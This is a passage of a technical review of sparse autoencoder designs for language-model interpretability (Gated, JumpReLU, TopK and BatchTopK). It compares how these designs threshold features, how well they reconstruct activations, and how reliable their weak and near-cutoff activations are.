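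Gated SAEs scored about 1 on a measure that equals 1 when reconstructions have no systematic bias in length. ReLU SAEs scored below 1, and their scores fell as the penalty increased. Gated SAEs also did better than other methods of correcting shrinkage. This fits what Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected, that an L1 penalty can harm the encoder weights and directions as well as the activation strengths.

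### JumpReLU and its substitute gradient

JumpReLU SAEs apply hard thresholding directly to the pre-activation, with a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature. Training learns these thresholds along with the weights. In place of the L1 penalty, the loss charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for every active feature:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 ,$$

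where $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of features active on the token. An activation of 0.1 now costs as much as an activation of 5. Since it usually contributes much less to the reconstruction, it is the first to go.

Researchers had avoided this penalty because gradient descent seems unable to use it. If a feature's pre-activation on a token is 3.2, moving the threshold from 3.0 to 3.1 changes nothing on that token, so the slope of the loss is zero. The loss jumps when the threshold passes 3.2, and then the slope is zero again. The slopes of the penalty and the reconstruction error therefore give no direction in which to move the threshold.

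The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, however, because every small rise in the threshold switches the feature off on a few tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its slope, which one can write as

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(C_i(\theta_i) - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of the feature's pre-activations at the threshold, which determines how many tokens a small change in the threshold would affect. $C_i(\theta_i)$ is the average increase in reconstruction error from removing an activation of exactly size $\theta_i$. Raising the threshold lowers the loss if this increase is smaller than $\lambda$, and lowering the threshold does so if it is larger.

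The slope is estimated from only those tokens in a batch whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3.0, the window runs from 2.95 to 3.05, and 5 of the 1,000 tokens in a batch fall inside it. Raising the threshold by 0.1 would then switch the feature off on about five tokens in a thousand and lower the sparsity penalty by $5\lambda$. The errors on the five tokens in the window indicate how much worse the reconstruction would become. The code implements this by giving the step an invented slope inside the window and a slope of zero elsewhere. Researchers call such a substitute gradient a straight-through estimator.

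A very narrow window contains too few tokens for a stable estimate, and a very wide one includes tokens that a small change in the threshold would not affect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a width of 0.001, after scaling the activation vectors to a standard size, and found that it worked across models and layers. The penalty affects only the thresholds. Training adjusts the weights and directions only to reduce the reconstruction error, so nothing pushes the activations of present concepts toward zero.

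The slope formula also gives a reason to expect more specific weak activations, at least in an idealised case. Suppose that a share $q$ of the activations at the threshold are correct in both presence and size, and that the best value for the rest is zero. With a direction of length one, removing a correct activation adds $\theta^2$ to the error, and removing a false one subtracts $\theta^2$. The threshold stops moving when

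$$(2q - 1)\,\theta^2 = \lambda .$$

This requires $q$ to be above one half. With $\lambda = 1$ and a threshold of 2, about 62% of the activations at the threshold would be correct. But in a ReLU SAE, almost all of the weakest activations could be false.

But "correct" here means useful for reconstruction, so the threshold would also keep activations that only compensate for features missing from the dictionary. How well the argument applies to a real SAE depends on how much of the activation vector the dictionary leaves unexplained.

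### TopK and BatchTopK

The encoder of a TopK SAE computes every pre-activation, keeps the $k$ largest on each token, and sets the others to zero. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty or learned threshold. Makhzani and Frey proposed the rule in 2013, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* applied it to GPT-2 and GPT-4, using SAEs with up to 16 million features.

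A feature that is never among the top $k$ gets no gradient and can stay off permanently. Without countermeasures, the researchers saw up to 90% of features die this way. They initialized each feature's encoder weights to its direction and added a loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones leave out. With both changes, only 7% of the features in the largest SAE were dead.

TopK limits how many features are active but not how weak an active feature may be. With $k = 3$, it discards both 4s on a token with pre-activations of 10, 8, 5, 4 and 4, but keeps the 0.3 and 0.2 on a token with pre-activations of 6, 0.3 and 0.2. Weak activations therefore remain mostly on tokens where few features have high pre-activations.

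Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to a whole batch. For $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest activations, regardless of which tokens they occur on. In a batch of these two tokens, it would keep six values: 10, 8, 5, 4 and 4 on one token and 6 on the other. In a trained BatchTopK SAE, some tokens had a single active feature and others more than 80. The special token at the beginning of a text, which carries little information, had very few active features.

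After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace this rule with a single fixed threshold estimated from several batches. The switch seems to do little harm. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, an SAE for GPT-2 Small had a reconstruction error of 1.155 with the fixed threshold, compared with an average of 1.160 for SAEs of the same type in the main evaluation.

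| SAE | When a feature is on | What keeps the number of active features low |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Its pre-activation is above zero | L1 penalty on the activations |
| Gated | Its gate value is above zero | L1 penalty on the gate values only |
| JumpReLU | Its pre-activation is above its own learned threshold | A fixed price per active feature |
| TopK | Its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest on the token | The choice of $k$ |
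| BatchTopK | Among the $nk$ largest in the batch during training, above one fixed threshold afterwards | The choice of $k$, as an average |

Bussmann and colleagues list as an advantage that their method lets one choose L0 directly, whereas JumpReLU requires trying several values of $\lambda$. However, *Jumping Ahead* includes a version of the JumpReLU loss that penalises any departure from a chosen L0, which makes the difference smaller.

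### Reconstruction at the same L0

Thresholds improved reconstruction in the 2024 comparisons. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as ReLU SAEs to reach a similar downstream loss, even though the ReLU SAEs had dictionaries 50% larger. TopK SAEs also reconstructed better than ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and the difference grew with dictionary size.

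Differences between the thresholded types are smaller and less consistent. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU better than gated SAEs and at least as good as TopK. Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small at every L0 they tried. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but lower downstream loss only at the smallest of three L0 values. These results are weak evidence for ranking the types, because each group tuned its own method and the SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens in *Jumping Ahead* but only 1 billion in the BatchTopK paper.

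Studies from 2026 still use these methods. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train TopK SAEs in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, and the GPT-2 Small study with the fixed threshold uses BatchTopK. *Beyond a Bag of Features* covers JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs for Google's Gemma models. A result about weak activations in ReLU SAEs, such as the Arabic feature's specificity of 25%, may not hold for these other SAEs.

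Winning these comparisons does not show that a method's weak activations are specific, since an SAE can also improve its reconstruction by mixing concepts.

### Whether weak activations become cleaner

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that explains features with n-grams (short sequences of tokens). The researchers took up to 16 random examples on which a feature was active. They cut each one down to the shortest ending that still produced at least half of the original activation, then checked which of the remaining tokens they could replace without losing the effect. The resulting patterns, with gaps where any token will do, together form the explanation of the feature.

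They scored each explanation by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of the feature's activations that fit the patterns, and precision is the share of matching texts on which the feature is active. For example, if a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the pattern "stop" has perfect recall because it covers every activation, but poor precision because the feature is off on most uses of the word.

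Because these scores describe the explanation, its recall is the feature's specificity and its precision is the feature's sensitivity, if we treat the patterns as the concept.

TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU SAEs with the same number of features and a similar L0. Their precision was slightly lower, but still more than 0.9 times that of the ReLU SAEs. The researchers take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations.

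The design partly suits the question because both sets of examples were random nonzero activations, so weak activations counted as often as they occurred. The autoencoders also had about the same L0 and number of features, so less frequent firing alone does not explain why the TopK features were more specific.

Still, n-grams capture only simple patterns. A feature for text about neuroscience would score badly even if it were very specific, and TopK features might have scored well because more of them activate on particular words. The two kinds of SAE also learned different dictionaries, so some of the gain may come from better directions rather than from the absence of weak activations. Applying TopK to a trained ReLU SAE and repeating the test could separate these two effects.

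The interpretability studies of JumpReLU compared it with other thresholded SAEs, so they cannot show what the threshold adds. In one, five people rated 405 features from 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, without knowing which type of SAE each came from. The raters saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths and judged whether each feature was mostly monosemantic. JumpReLU, gated and TopK features received similar ratings. With 135 features of each type, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

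In the other study, the language model Gemini Flash wrote explanations for 1,000 features in each of 154 SAEs, then used each explanation to predict that feature's activations. On average, its predictions correlated slightly better with the activations of JumpReLU features than with those of gated ones. This result is weaker evidence about weak activations because Gemini made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, and because a correlation depends mostly on large values. Even an untrained JumpReLU SAE with random weights scored clearly above zero, though well below the trained ones.

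In a blind comparison of gated and ReLU SAEs, raters judged 342 features from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, they scored gated features 0.13 higher on average, with an uncertainty range from 0 to 0.26. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues had asked the raters to explain, in particular, the examples that activated each feature most strongly. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about weak activations, where a threshold should make the difference.

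Thresholds have not solved the problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* acknowledges that a large fraction of its features' random activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic, even though TopK had already removed the weakest ones. In a later post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom had developed JumpReLU SAEs, list small activations that do not seem interpretable among the flaws of current SAEs.

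None of these studies measured specificity at each activation strength for ReLU and thresholded SAEs of the same model. A fair comparison would match activations by size, because the two kinds of SAE have different minimum activations. If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 2, its weakest activations are just above 2 and should be compared with the ReLU feature's activations of about that size. Any gain in specificity there would have to come from a better dictionary or better encoder weights, not from deleting weaker activations.

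### Features that are on very often

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tend to contain some features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these are usually hard for people and language models to interpret. In the JumpReLU paper's SAEs, fewer than 0.06% of the about 131,000 features were active this often, or fewer than 80 per SAE. But 75 such features would make up at least 7.5 of the active features on an average token, a noticeable part of an L0 below 100.

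A feature that fires this often cannot be specific to a rare concept. If a concept is present on 0.1% of tokens and the feature is active on 10%, the feature's specificity is at most 1%, even if it fires every time the concept is present.

Smith and colleagues explain that the penalty in JumpReLU SAEs allows such features because it equals, on average, $\lambda$ times the sum of the features' firing frequencies. One feature active on 20% of tokens therefore adds the same amount to the penalty as twenty features active on 1% each. If the frequent feature improves the reconstruction more, training will favor it. A similar argument applies to TopK, which fixes the total number of activations but not how they are distributed over the features.

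Their repair adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency. If feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \left( 1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0} \right),$$

where $p_0$ is the frequency at which the added term becomes as large as the original one. With $p_0 = 10\%$, the feature active on 20% of tokens costs $0.6\lambda$, while the twenty features active on 1% cost only $0.22\lambda$ together. Features that are active on far less than 10% of tokens pay almost the same price as before.

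In SAEs with 131,000 features for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely eliminated the features that activated very often. It left the rest of the frequency distribution mostly unchanged and raised the reconstruction error only slightly at a given L0. The SAEs still compared well with TopK and gated SAEs.

Whether these autoencoders were more interpretable depends on how one averages over features. A plain average showed no clear pattern, because a few dozen features hardly affect it. Smith and colleagues prefer to weight each feature by how often it fires, so that the average describes the features active on a typical token. In their extreme example, a plain average would rate an SAE highly even though most of its features each detect one pair of words and a few uninterpretable features, active all the time, do all the reconstruction.

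The new penalty tended to improve the weighted average. For nearly all the SAEs, scores fell as L0 rose. With the new penalty, the scores rose again at high L0, which the researchers could not explain. Gated SAEs seemed to do best at low L0.

The researchers are unsure whether the penalty is an improvement. Some very frequent features may represent something real that nobody has understood yet. The penalty might also split one uninterpretable feature into several less frequent ones that are just as uninterpretable. For example, if a feature active on 20% of tokens became four features each active on 5%, the count of very frequent features would fall by one, but the number of meaningless activations would stay the same.

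### Features near the cutoff

Like any hard threshold, the TopK cutoff lets a tiny change in the input switch a feature on or off. Training also does nothing to make the values just below the cutoff accurate, because they are set to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* let more than $k$ features through in trained TopK SAEs. Unlike in ReLU SAEs, the reconstruction improved only slightly before it became much worse, which the paper describes as overfitting to $k$. Someone who lowers the cutoff of a TopK SAE to recover missed concepts should therefore expect mostly noise.

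Multi-TopK fixes this by training with two numbers of active features at once. It adds one eighth of the reconstruction error with $4k$ features to the error with $k$ features. The reconstruction then keeps improving as more features are used, and a fixed threshold works as well as a fixed number of features, but the reconstruction is slightly worse at the original $k$.

Huang and colleagues studied how the cutoff affects sensitivity. They paraphrased texts and counted how often a feature that was active on the original was still active on the paraphrase. Features active on between 0.5% and 5% of the data, which they call rare, stayed active 65% of the time in a GPT-2 SAE with 3,072 features and $k = 32$, and 58% of the time in one with 12,288 features and $k = 128$. Features active on at least half of the data stayed active more than 95% of the time in both.

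With 12,288 features and $k = 128$, the average feature is active on at most about 1% of the data, so an ordinary feature counts as "rare". The stable "common" features are active so often that Smith and colleagues would class them as very frequent.

Huang and colleagues varied the number of features and $k$ separately to find the cause. The number of features made little difference, but as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, average sensitivity for rare features fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Reconstruction improved over the same range. The size of the effect is uncertain, since other SAEs with 12,288 features and $k = 128$ scored 58%, well above the average for that $k$.

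Their explanation is that a higher $k$ lowers the cutoff to a level where many features have nearly equal activations, so a small change in wording can reorder them. In the SAEs with the highest $k$, the lowest activation kept exceeded the next one by less than 0.01 on 54% of the texts. Active features closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. In one case, a feature ranked 128th, 0.022 above the cutoff, fell to 155th on a paraphrase.

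This is further evidence that weak activations are unreliable, and it does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the features, but it may exaggerate the problem. The researchers trained the SAEs on individual tokens but measured sensitivity on the average of a text's activation vectors. Averaging mixes the concepts of many tokens at reduced strength, which probably puts more activations near the cutoff than a single token would. Some features also represent particular words, so they should switch off when a paraphrase replaces those words.

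The repair that Huang and colleagues propose is an additional penalty on the order of the readings. If feature $i$ is active on a text, and $a_i$ is its reading on the paraphrase, the penalty is proportional to the average of

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - (a_i - B)\big)$$

over the active features. Here $B$ is a kind of average of the readings of the eight features just below the cutoff on the paraphrase, and $\gamma$ is the lead that the active feature should have over them. On texts that had played no part in developing the method, sensitivity for rare features rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, and the reconstruction error hardly changed.

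Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity. The penalty that worked left as many values close to the cutoff as before, but changed which features ended up above it. Its benefit was 8.8 percentage points for GPT-2 on the new texts, 1.7 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and −0.8 for Gemma-2-9B. The rescued activations are more consistent, but nobody has shown that they are more specific.

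Adding a word can also switch features off. *Beyond a Bag of Features* points out that this is unavoidable with TopK. If $k$ features are already active on "shovel" and "yellow shovel" activates a new one, one of the old ones must switch off. A separate threshold for each feature removes this limit, but even in SAEs without a fixed number of active features, adding one or more adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active on the noun.

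When the researchers added a single adjective in one small Gemma model, about 80% of the lost features that had already been active in an earlier layer had a pre-activation close to zero on the noun. For JumpReLU SAEs, they defined "close to zero" as no further from zero than the feature's own threshold. Some of the lost features may therefore have had a small positive pre-activation, which a ReLU would have kept as a weak activation.
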